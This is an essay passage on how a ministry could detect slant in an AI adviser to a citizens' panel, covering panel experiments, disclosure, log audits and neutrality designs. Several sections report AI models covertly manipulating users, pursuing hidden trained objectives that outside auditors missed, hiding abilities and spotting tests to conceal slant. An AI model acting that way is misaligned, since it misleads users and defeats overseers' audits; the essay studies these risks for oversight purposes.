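The comparison needs several panels with the adviser and several without, because people who deliberate together influence each other, so a hundred members of the same panel do not count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the final averages of unassisted panels vary with a standard deviation of 5 points because different people turned up and said different things. Applying the 16/*d*² rule from earlier to whole panels, detecting a 7-point effect would take about eight panels with the adviser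 and eight without, and detecting the 3.4-point effect of a concealed slant would take about 35 of each. No ministry will pay for that on every question, though a government might for an irreversible decision.

Simulated panels would be much cheaper than human ones. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen new models with simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation shows something unusual. This approach may work for short conversations, but *Can LLMs deliberate?* gives reason to doubt that it would work for panels. Groups of language models showed much less diversity of perspective than human groups (6.5 versus 18.8 on the paper's measure), and discussion made the models' views diverge, whereas it made people's views converge.

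The ministry should also compare more than the averages. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much deliberation changes people's order from lowest to highest. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everybody keeps their place and falls as people change places. If people change places a lot in the unassisted panels, while the adviser moves everyone up by about the same amount, the difference deserves investigation even when the averages agree.

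Keeping AI out of deliberation requires human-written briefings, sessions without phones and an anonymous question at the end about AI use. Organisers also have to decide which tools count as AI, because they already use automated systems to help run discussions, as in the experiment that *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes. A program that only allocates speaking time seems harmless, but one that summarises the arguments could reintroduce bias.

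These precautions would probably expose a large accidental slant. But a deliberate manipulator could try to influence the unassisted panels too, for example by feeding material to their experts.

Finally, the ministry should decide before any of the panels meet what it will do if they disagree. One option is to let the unassisted panels decide. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models "well clear" of formal democratic decisions while using them to improve informal public debate.

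The ministry could also postpone anything irreversible and investigate the gap. It could give some of the unassisted panels a written version of the adviser's main facts and arguments, after competing experts had checked them and added what was missing. If those panels moved from 40 to 52, most of the gap would be due to reasons that had survived criticism. If they stayed near 40, something else probably moved the first group, such as flattery or the missing figures on food bills.

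This second test would fail against an adviser that can produce the kind of argument Dai fears, one that is extremely convincing but wrong, because the argument would also persuade the experts and the other panels. The ministry should therefore keep a few panels that never see the adviser's material. It should also let people who have not talked to the adviser decide what to do next, since those who have may be sure that the other panels are mistaken.

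## Can disclosure and outside audits reveal an adviser's influence?

Running extra panels is slow and expensive, so the ministry could also examine the adviser. An examination might reveal that the adviser is an AI, what instructions its operator gave it, whether it favors one side across many conversations, and whether its training gave it an aim that nobody wrote down. A notice that the adviser is an AI is the easiest of these to provide, but it helps the least.

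### Labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

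Labels do no better in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The likely reason is that 98 to 99% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. Panel members will also know they are talking to an AI.

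Knowing that an adviser is an AI may make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The partner was always a language model, but some people believed it was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used words like "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position and changed their minds more.

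Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume an AI's position is fixed, so they don't argue with it and aren't reminded of the reasons for their original view. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer, which fits what Gallegos and colleagues found.

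*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes contrary evidence from a study of 554 people. Discussing Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model weakened participants' belief in them, and the effect was larger when people thought they were talking to a human. Perhaps the effect depends on the topic. The ministry could still, at no cost, encourage panel members to argue with the adviser, but arguing back protects bad opinions as well as good ones.

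### Published instructions

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do helps more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specific position, use facts and evidence, and hide its goal. Support for that position rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups, and people argued back more.

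It is less clear that these people judged better. The instructions gave them a reason to distrust the chatbot but no help in telling its good arguments from its bad ones, so they may have discounted both. Even after reading that the chatbot had been instructed to promote a position covertly, they moved 6.3 points towards it.

Disclosure can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to readings from participants' bodies. After the researchers disclosed this, participants rated the chatbot less persuasive, but there was no matching drop in how much their attitudes changed. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

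Showing users a chatbot's instructions protects them only if those are the instructions it actually runs on. An operator normally gives a chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that users do not see. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 that morning, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic.

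According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. The unauthorized change in May was easy to notice because it was clumsy. If someone had told an AI adviser on animal welfare to leave out food bills whenever a panel member asked about hens, nobody on the panel would have noticed.

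The published prompts were also incomplete. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and the company's account blamed a prompt that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was still updating by hand.

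That same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, was that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. Reading the earlier prompt would not have warned anyone of the behaviour, because it came from the model's own reasoning.

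The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as publishing their chatbots' system prompts and six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as not doing so. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps, but not products that other firms build on its models. If a contractor builds the panel's adviser, the contractor's instructions will be the ones that matter. The ministry should therefore have the right to copy the prompt from the running system, without notice, rather than accept the version the contractor sends.

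### Conversation logs

As an adviser can lean one way without any instruction to do so, auditors also need to look at what it tells people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest. One grade was for "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that the AI's values would override the user's own:

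- None: the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- Mild: the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right and wrong, with requests like "tell me if I'm a good person".
- Severe: the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

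Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild ones in about 1 in 70. The researchers also graded the risk of distorted beliefs and actions. They found moderate or severe risk of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. A discussion of farm animals probably belongs under society and culture.

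In the moderate and severe cases involving values, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves ("am I wrong?") and rarely disputed it. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. A ministry that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore not detect the risk and might be falsely reassured.

These grades measure how much judgement people hand over, not the direction in which an adviser pushes them. The panel member who heard only true figures about hens, and never asked for a verdict, could easily be graded "none". Her log would not show what view she would have reached if she had heard the full case.

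For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues also looked only at single conversations, so they could not follow one person over several months. They found no case in which Claude had actually distorted someone's values. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

The grading is also rough. On a four-level scale, Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but two people picking levels at random would come that close about 63% of the time.

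An experiment can show whether the conversations that look suspicious are the ones that influence people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies for Google DeepMind on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated their view again. They then decided whether to act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money.

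Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A control group read information cards. If the groups were equal in size, each study had about 370 people per condition, which by the 16/*d*² rule is enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations.

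Gemini could behave manipulatively when instructed to, and it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a test on American investors may be a poor guide to how an adviser would affect a British panel on animals. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, so an auditor who only counted those techniques could approve an adviser that strongly influenced its users.

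The control group's cards were also deliberately one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It would understate the total effect of a slanted adviser compared with balanced information.

### Automatic checks for slant

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes tools that could do some of the auditors' work. "Rhetoric highlighting" would underline loaded language, selective quotation and misused citations as people read, with a one-line explanation of each problem. Assuming five AI queries per sentence, Forethought calculates that an hour's reading would use about 3 million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge). This would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds of dollars, which is too much for everyday browsing but possibly worth paying for a national panel.

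"Reliability tracking" would collect a source's past statements, check its factual claims against primary sources and its predictions against what happened, and publish the scores. An adviser could earn a good score for its statistics on hen housing, but its opinion on how much hens matter couldn't be scored because there is no agreed standard to check it against.

Forethought also proposes "epistemic virtue evals", public tests of whether an AI is unbiased, resists flattery and expresses the right amount of confidence. These include flip tests, which swap the organisation or ideology attached to a position while leaving everything else the same. An auditor could give the adviser the same study of hen welfare twice, crediting it first to an animal charity and then to a meat producers' association. If it consistently found more faults in the association's version, the auditor could tell that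 the adviser was biased without first deciding how hens should be treated. AI companies run related tests of political even-handedness on their own models.

These are mostly design proposals, although early versions of some tools exist. They should work best against an accidental slant and worst against an adviser that makes only true statements but chooses them carefully. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their AI-written messages before anyone read them, and the messages still shifted people's views by nearly ten points. A highlighter would not mark anything in an adviser's accurate account of hen farming that omitted food bills.

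Auditors need a list of what an adviser should mention before they can notice an omission. Forethought's tests would reward balanced summaries, but somebody has to decide what balance requires. For the panel, competing experts could agree on the twenty most important considerations, and auditors could count how often the adviser raised each one. If the adviser raised injuries to hens in 80% of conversations and food bills in 5%, the ministry would want to know why. The count still wouldn't measure differences in emphasis, and the experts might leave the same consideration off their list that the adviser omits.

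### Aims hidden in training

An adviser's instructions and ordinary conversations might look fine even if its training had given it an aim that it pursued only in certain circumstances. To test whether auditors could find such an aim, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, then asked four teams to investigate. In the results, which Anthropic published in 2025, the three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data all found the objective, while the fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

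Like the fourth team, most outside auditors lack access to a model's weights and training data, because companies rarely share them. The successful teams also had good reason to think there was something to find, and limited time to find it. A ministry would not know whether the adviser it was auditing had a hidden aim, so if the search found nothing, the adviser might have no such aim or the auditors might have missed it.

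Auditors did worse in a later exercise led by UK AISI. One team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and the auditing team could not reliably tell them from honest models. Developers have also reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, so an adviser might well be able to detect a test and hide its slant.

Auditors can make their test questions harder to detect by copying the way panel members write and mixing the questions in with real ones. They can then compare the answers. But a capable model might still spot an imitation, because a real member mentions her farm, returns to yesterday's argument and makes spelling mistakes. The panel's own conversations are therefore the safest evidence.

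### Who audits the auditors?

Members might be less candid about their doubts if they expected a stranger to read those conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having an AI group and summarise conversations, so that no researcher read them, but then everyone has to trust that AI. For a panel of a hundred, it would be simpler to ask members for permission and remove their names, though some will refuse, and they may be the ones with the most unusual conversations.

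Much of the evidence comes from companies examining their own products. Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini. Both companies published their methods, and Anthropic's results were unflattering, but a grader built by the same company may share the adviser's assumptions. If the grader and the adviser both treated ordinary uses of animals as needing no justification, the grader would not flag that assumption.

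Outside auditors have interests too. The animal charity and the producers' association would each like to certify an adviser that favored its position. The ministry could let both examine the same system and publish their tests, so that each could repeat the other's. Forethought likewise thinks that tools for rating reliability need methods that others can audit. It expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival tools.

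Auditors with opposing views and full access to an adviser would probably catch most accidental slants and make deliberate ones riskier. But if the adviser were far more persuasive than any human, an auditor who questioned it for weeks might become convinced that its slanted view was correct.

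## Can an adviser stay neutral and still be useful on moral questions?

Auditors who look for a slant need some idea of what an adviser without one would be like. On moral questions there may be no such adviser, for the following reason:

1. Useful moral advice selects considerations, ranks them and evaluates them.
2. Each of these choices favours some conclusions over others.
3. So a useful adviser influences what its users conclude, and an adviser without influence would be useless.

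If all influence counts as steering, the ministry has to choose between an adviser that steers the animal panel and one that doesn't help it.

The first premise is too strong. An adviser can check a panel member's arithmetic, define "sentience" or look up how many hens live outdoors without deciding what matters. But members will also ask what they ought to consider. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) imagine a diner called Flora whose friends have been arguing about food. She wants to know whether a fish can suffer, what life was like for the chickens and how many resources each dish used. Each question has a factual answer, but she could ask dozens more, such as what farm workers are paid, and an assistant that answers only three has to select them.

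The second premise is nearly right. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's values even though they were instructed not to advocate any. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, warns that moral chatbots carry ethical assumptions that may be unclear to developers and users. He cites a finding that newer versions of ChatGPT tend to give utilitarian answers, which judge acts by their effect on total well-being. That tendency would matter a great deal on this panel because utilitarians usually count the suffering of animals.

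The ministry can randomize some choices, such as which argument each member hears first, so that they don't push the panel as a whole in one direction. Suppose that members who hear the case for animals first end up 4 points higher than they otherwise would, and those who hear about costs first end up 4 points lower. If fifty members get each order, the effects cancel in the panel's average, though not for any individual. But the ministry cannot choose at random which arguments deserve a hearing, or how well the adviser should present them.

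Even if both premises were true, an adviser could influence a member without steering her. Correct figures about hens, for example, can influence her for reasons she would accept if she were fully informed. But a real difficulty remains when a member's informed view is a range rather than a single figure, because the adviser's choices will help decide where in that range she settles. Since every design will have some influence, the ministry should ask how each design influences members.

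### Working from the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, try to avoid imposing values on users by having users supply them. They start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the artificial moral advisor would tell each user what they ought to do given their own principles. Many people can't state their principles, so the advisor would ask them about particular cases and work out rules that fit their answers. Users could also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.

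On the panel, this adviser might ask a member about dogs, pigs and hens and infer that she thinks equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it. It would then tell her that by her own principle she should answer close to 100, a number she finds absurd. Giubilini and Savulescu see such conflicts as a strength of the design, because they push her towards reflective equilibrium. They give the example of a utilitarian who finds the advice on charity too demanding and decides to give away a third of his income instead of half.

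But the principles may not be entirely hers. O'Neill and colleagues call outside influences on such assistants inescapable. Her answers will fit several principles, and the adviser has to pick one. If it fills the gaps by looking at what similar people think, it may present their values to her as her own. Giubilini and Savulescu would also let moral experts set "moral filters" that limit which principles the adviser accepts, for example so that it never advises killing people. On a panel about animals, a filter that protects only people is not neutral. Giubilini and Savulescu also don't want the adviser to stay neutral for ever. They reject relativism and hope that it will draw people towards more objective moral codes, as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader".

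Landes and colleagues object that this design encourages obedience. They distinguish authority machines, whose advice people take on trust, from inspiration machines, which help people see the reasons for themselves. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they have little reason to question a machine that is supposed to apply them. The panel member might accept a figure of 90 without following the steps behind it, and would then miss any slant in them.

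Matthieu Queloz's objection would apply even if she followed every step. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), he argues that moral truths may really conflict, so people can't work out what to do by completing a consistent system. They have to judge what is most important in each case. He discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values bearing on a situation and scores the relevance of each. GPT-4 wrote Kaleido's training data, so the score reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value. A better model might predict what the user herself would find relevant, but she would still have to ask what she should do, and Queloz thinks nobody else can answer that for her. Even if she decided to always follow the model, she would still have to work out when and how to do so.

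Queloz's argument is persuasive for his own example, choosing a career. It is less persuasive for the panel, which has to recommend a policy for everyone rather than discover what matters most to each member. Still, he adds that sometimes the point of a decision is that it should be ours, which is one reason to have citizens' panels. His *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) extends the criticism from personalised advisers to those that give everyone the same advice. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), Lang would keep personalised advisers but have them confront users with gaps between their stated values and their behaviour.

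### Asking questions

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020. It would ask a panel member what she means by "natural", what evidence she has that hens suffer, and whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. Lara develops the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) because he thinks the own-principles design leaves people able only to accept or reject a recommendation. He notes that Savulescu himself conceded, in earlier work with Hannah Maslen, that such a system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

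Lara wants the assistant to be neutral about substantive values, such as how much animals matter, but to insist on procedural ones, such as logic, clear concepts and respect for the facts. It would have no human or animal form and would not imitate users' emotions, so that they would not grow attached to it. Users could stop the conversation at any time to ask where its information came from.

Landes and colleagues support this design because someone who has seen the reasons for herself no longer depends on the machine's honesty or expertise. In one of their examples, a biologist finds a real mistake in her paper after being prompted by a colleague's running joke about bad statistics. But they point out that a machine can assert a view by asking a question, as when it asks a diner whether she is sure she wants the steak instead of the vegan pizza.

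A questioner can also steer people on purpose. Teng and colleagues' chatbot shifted moral ratings by asking questions and raising considerations. On the panel, a biased questioner could make every member who gave a low number defend it and leave the high numbers unchallenged. Lara expects people to be more strongly motivated by conclusions they have worked for. If so, steering through questions would be harder to undo than a plain recommendation.

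The procedural values are also less neutral than they look. Lara holds that moral reasons must come from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to the interests of all. Whether "all" includes hens or only people nearly settles the panel's question. He also suggests using virtual reality to understand how others think and feel, without necessarily wanting to help them. But a member who had spent ten minutes in a simulation as a caged hen, and none as a parent who can't afford the eggs, might find it hard to understand the hen without wanting to help it.

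Even asking people to be consistent can steer them toward particular views. Queloz argues that if values really conflict, removing the contradictions distorts those values. Someone who dotes on her dog but eats pork may have made a mistake that a good questioner would expose, or she may care about both suffering and companionship, and no single principle may cover both. Lara expects consistency, precision and accurate facts to rule out many widely accepted moral positions. If he is right, an AI adviser that applies these standards will have a great deal of influence, though people can at least check the reasons for it.

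Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave five language models four personas: a Socratic one, a comforting "guardian angel", a "rational counselor", and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other approaches. Coders rated the transcripts on six qualities, including neutrality about values and willingness to challenge the user. The Socratic persona had the highest average, 5.95 out of 7, against 5.64 for the virtue exemplar, but the paper ranks the virtue exemplar first because it multiplies each average by a score for evenness across the six qualities. Ratings for challenge tended to fall as ratings for rapport rose, so a companionable adviser may be a poor critic. Nobody seeking advice took part, and one researcher rated most of the transcripts alone. The study is evidence that models can adopt these personas, but it can't show which one helps people judge better.

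### Stating a view openly

A third adviser would tell the member that it favours a figure of about 60, give its reasons, and name the cost to poor families as the best objection. This design hides less than the other two, though it seems the least neutral. The member knows which way the adviser leans and can ask it to argue the other side. But openness is only a partial defence. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment kept half its effect after people had read its instructions.

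Landes and colleagues think that even a flat assertion can make people reflect, if they treat it as something to examine. Getting them to do so is hard, because people who see the adviser as an authority will follow it and those who think it is bluffing will ignore it.

The open adviser's main danger is that it talks to many people. If a hundred members hear its view, they are likely to move the same way, whether the view is right or wrong, while an adviser that misreads members' own principles will probably push some of them too high and others too low. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, reject a single oracle, and one alternative is to consult advisers from several traditions.

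The ministry could also combine the designs. Members would write down a figure, answer the adviser's questions, write down a second figure, and only then see the adviser's own view and vote. The gap between the second figure and the vote would roughly measure how much the adviser's opinion had moved them after the questioning. This would help against an accidental slant, but a dishonest operator could still have the adviser state a moderate view of 50 while its questions pushed people towards 80.

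### Neutrality rules and tests

Public argument about neutral AI has mostly concerned party politics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality can't be achieved because it is subjective and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and the way people use a system. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, much as some flat maps distort the globe less than others, so developers can still try to approximate it. They describe eight ways to do this, including refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views, saying openly when an answer leans one way, and relying on a variety of models. Refusing leaves the panel member without the help she asked for, though it might look like the safest option.

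Developers have written similar standards into the documents that describe how their models should behave. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, which can include selective emphasis or refusing to discuss controversial topics. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. On the panel, such an adviser would say how most hens live but be reluctant to say how much their suffering should count.

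Developers can measure even-handedness by giving a model matched requests from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and another against it, and grading whether it helps both equally well. Roytburg (2025) reported one such result in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. A high score means the model treats the two sides alike. The score doesn't measure what people believe after talking to the model, and two equally weak essays could count as even-handed.

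Another method is to ask the public. *AI's Political Architecture* reports a study, conducted with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, of how Americans perceived the models released by late summer 2025. Respondents judged Musk's Grok the most left-wing in its answers to contentious questions, so an owner's politics are a poor guide to how people will perceive a model. The results also matter commercially because, as *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* explains, the US government requires the AI that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral.

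Balance between political parties is the wrong standard for an adviser to the animal panel. Most voters on both the left and the right eat meat, so an adviser could get a perfect score for balance while assuming that ordinary uses of animals need no defence, which is the assumption the panel is supposed to examine.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) distinguishes neutrality from fairness, which often requires more because it also concerns power: what evidence people see, how it is framed, and who takes part in the discussion. The hens can't take part, so the process might be unfair to them even if the adviser is neutral between all hundred members.

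### What would good influence be?

Strict neutrality has a moral downside if the adviser can see something its users have missed. How serious the downside is depends on what counts as good influence, and people who have thought hard about this disagree.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wants AIs to do what he calls human-like philosophy. Philosophers extend concepts that work in familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, as people do when they ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people can still care that it is done in a way they would endorse, and he wants AIs to do it that way. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of this and thinks the main difficulty is making them disposed to do it. He considers manipulation the urgent case, because AIs may soon be able to influence people in ways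 that no existing rule or habit clearly covers.

This standard allows a lot of influence. An adviser could tell a member that her views on dogs commit her to better conditions for pigs, if she would endorse that extension of her views. The standard resembles Tarsney's test and has the same weakness, since nobody can observe what she would endorse. Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve such problems before they build advanced AI. He would first build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to work on the harder questions.

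Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, worries more that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of present-day humans. The essay, a personal guest post for Forethought, argues that if there are moral truths, most of the future's possible value depends on finding them. In population ethics, for example, totalists want the largest possible sum of well-being, while critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if it goes better than some threshold. A world that is ideal under one theory might have about 1% of the possible value under the other, or even be bad.

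The essay proposes that, if there are no moral truths, AIs should act on behalf of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after reflection. Its author guesses that this compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody guided by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If these guesses are roughly right, an adviser that kept its moral conclusions to itself could lose nearly all the value at stake. The essay therefore describes the restrictions that stop today's models from giving real opinions as "sanitization".

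It does not recommend handing over decisions to AIs until there is strong evidence that they are not scheming, are good at philosophy, are willing to change their minds, and have stable preferences. They should also have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

Some of these tests would work poorly on an adviser far more persuasive than any human. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but their verdict would mean little if the AI could have talked them into it. A good record in business doesn't prove that an AI gives good moral advice either, because no later event will reveal whether 55 was the right weight for animal suffering in the way that profits reveal whether a business decision worked.

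The essay also concedes that people might not believe an AI whose moral conclusions differed from their own. This is a good reason for the panel to prefer advisers whose arguments members can follow. Members who move from 40 to 55 because they understood an argument can explain it to other citizens and change their minds when somebody finds a flaw in it, while those who moved because they trusted the adviser would have to go back and ask it.

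## Do counterarguments and alternative framings offset an adviser's slant?

Panel members can abandon a flawed argument only if somebody shows them the flaw. The easiest way to do this is to have the adviser point it out. After each important answer, the adviser would reword the question and then give the strongest case against its own answer. Rewording the question is meant to counter framing effects, which are changes in people's choices when a question's wording changes but its content doesn't.

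### The same facts in other words

In a classic demonstration of framing, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to play safe with gains but take risks to avoid losses. University staff and physicians showed the same pattern.

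An adviser could do something similar with hens. Suppose better housing would add 4 pence to the price of an egg and cut the share of hens that die each year from 6% to 5%. The country has 20 million hens, and a family of five eats about 1,000 eggs a year. To steer the panel towards a high figure, the adviser could accurately describe the reform as saving 200,000 hens a year for 4 pence an egg. To steer it towards a low figure, the adviser could just as accurately describe the reform as adding £40 to a family's annual food bill to reduce hen deaths by one percentage point.

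A member who reads both descriptions may notice that her reaction depends on the wording. This is useful because people are normally unaware of how else a question could be worded. But Tversky and Kahneman add that people who discover such a conflict often don't know which preference to give up. They compare it to seeing the relative heights of two mountains change as one travels. Unlike the height of a mountain, though, how much a hen's death matters can't be measured. The adviser could offer a third description that puts costs and benefits on the same scale. It could point out that if a hen lays 300 eggs a year, the family's £40 pays for better housing for about three hens, but it would be choosing that framing too.

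Framing effects in politics are usually smaller than in the disease problem. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes overall, but small ones in studies where people saw competing frames. This somewhat supports restating the question in different terms.

### Considering the opposite

Counterarguments are meant to correct people's habit of examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, which is a different bias from an adviser's slant. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy in two experiments, one on evidence about social issues and one on impressions of personality. In the first, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves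 whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way, which reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair. Materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility also helped.

The technique also works on numbers. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested figure had less influence on experts' estimates if the experts first listed arguments against it. So if the adviser suggests 60 to panel members, they should write down why 60 might be wrong before they vote.

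In these experiments, people did at least some of the work of finding objections themselves. An adviser that supplies the objections is closer to what researchers call a two-sided message. Outside advertising, messages that raise opposing arguments and rebut them tend to be more persuasive than one-sided messages, and people find them more credible. Messages that leave the opposing arguments unrebutted tend to be less persuasive than one-sided ones. A rule that the adviser must mention objections could therefore make a slanted adviser more persuasive if it is allowed to rebut them. The ministry should require the adviser to put the objection last and not reply to it.

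This rule alone is unlikely to have a large effect. *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O’Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of such choices, including the choice between one-sided and two-sided messages. The choices made little difference on average, and their effects were inconsistent from case to case.

### Corrections and an accuracy rule

Counterarguments can be effective against false claims of fact. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, the model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief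 rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o produced similar results. People rated the case for the conspiracy as better argued and more informative than the case against it, and they rated the AI as about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

People who had heard the case for the theory then read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. Next, they talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

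The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because the correction came at once and the second AI could read both the earlier conversation and the first AI's hidden instructions. The notice may also have contributed to the result, and a panel with a slanted adviser would get no such notice. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that misinformation partly survives correction, especially when people have come up with reasons for it themselves. A Socratic adviser that misled its users would encourage them to come up with such reasons.

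The third experiment tested whether telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments would prevent the damage. With this rule, its case for the conspiracy raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without it, while its case against remained about as effective. In some conversations, the model was supposed to promote the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 had no accuracy rule but mostly argued against the theory even when told to raise belief in it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points under the same instructions.

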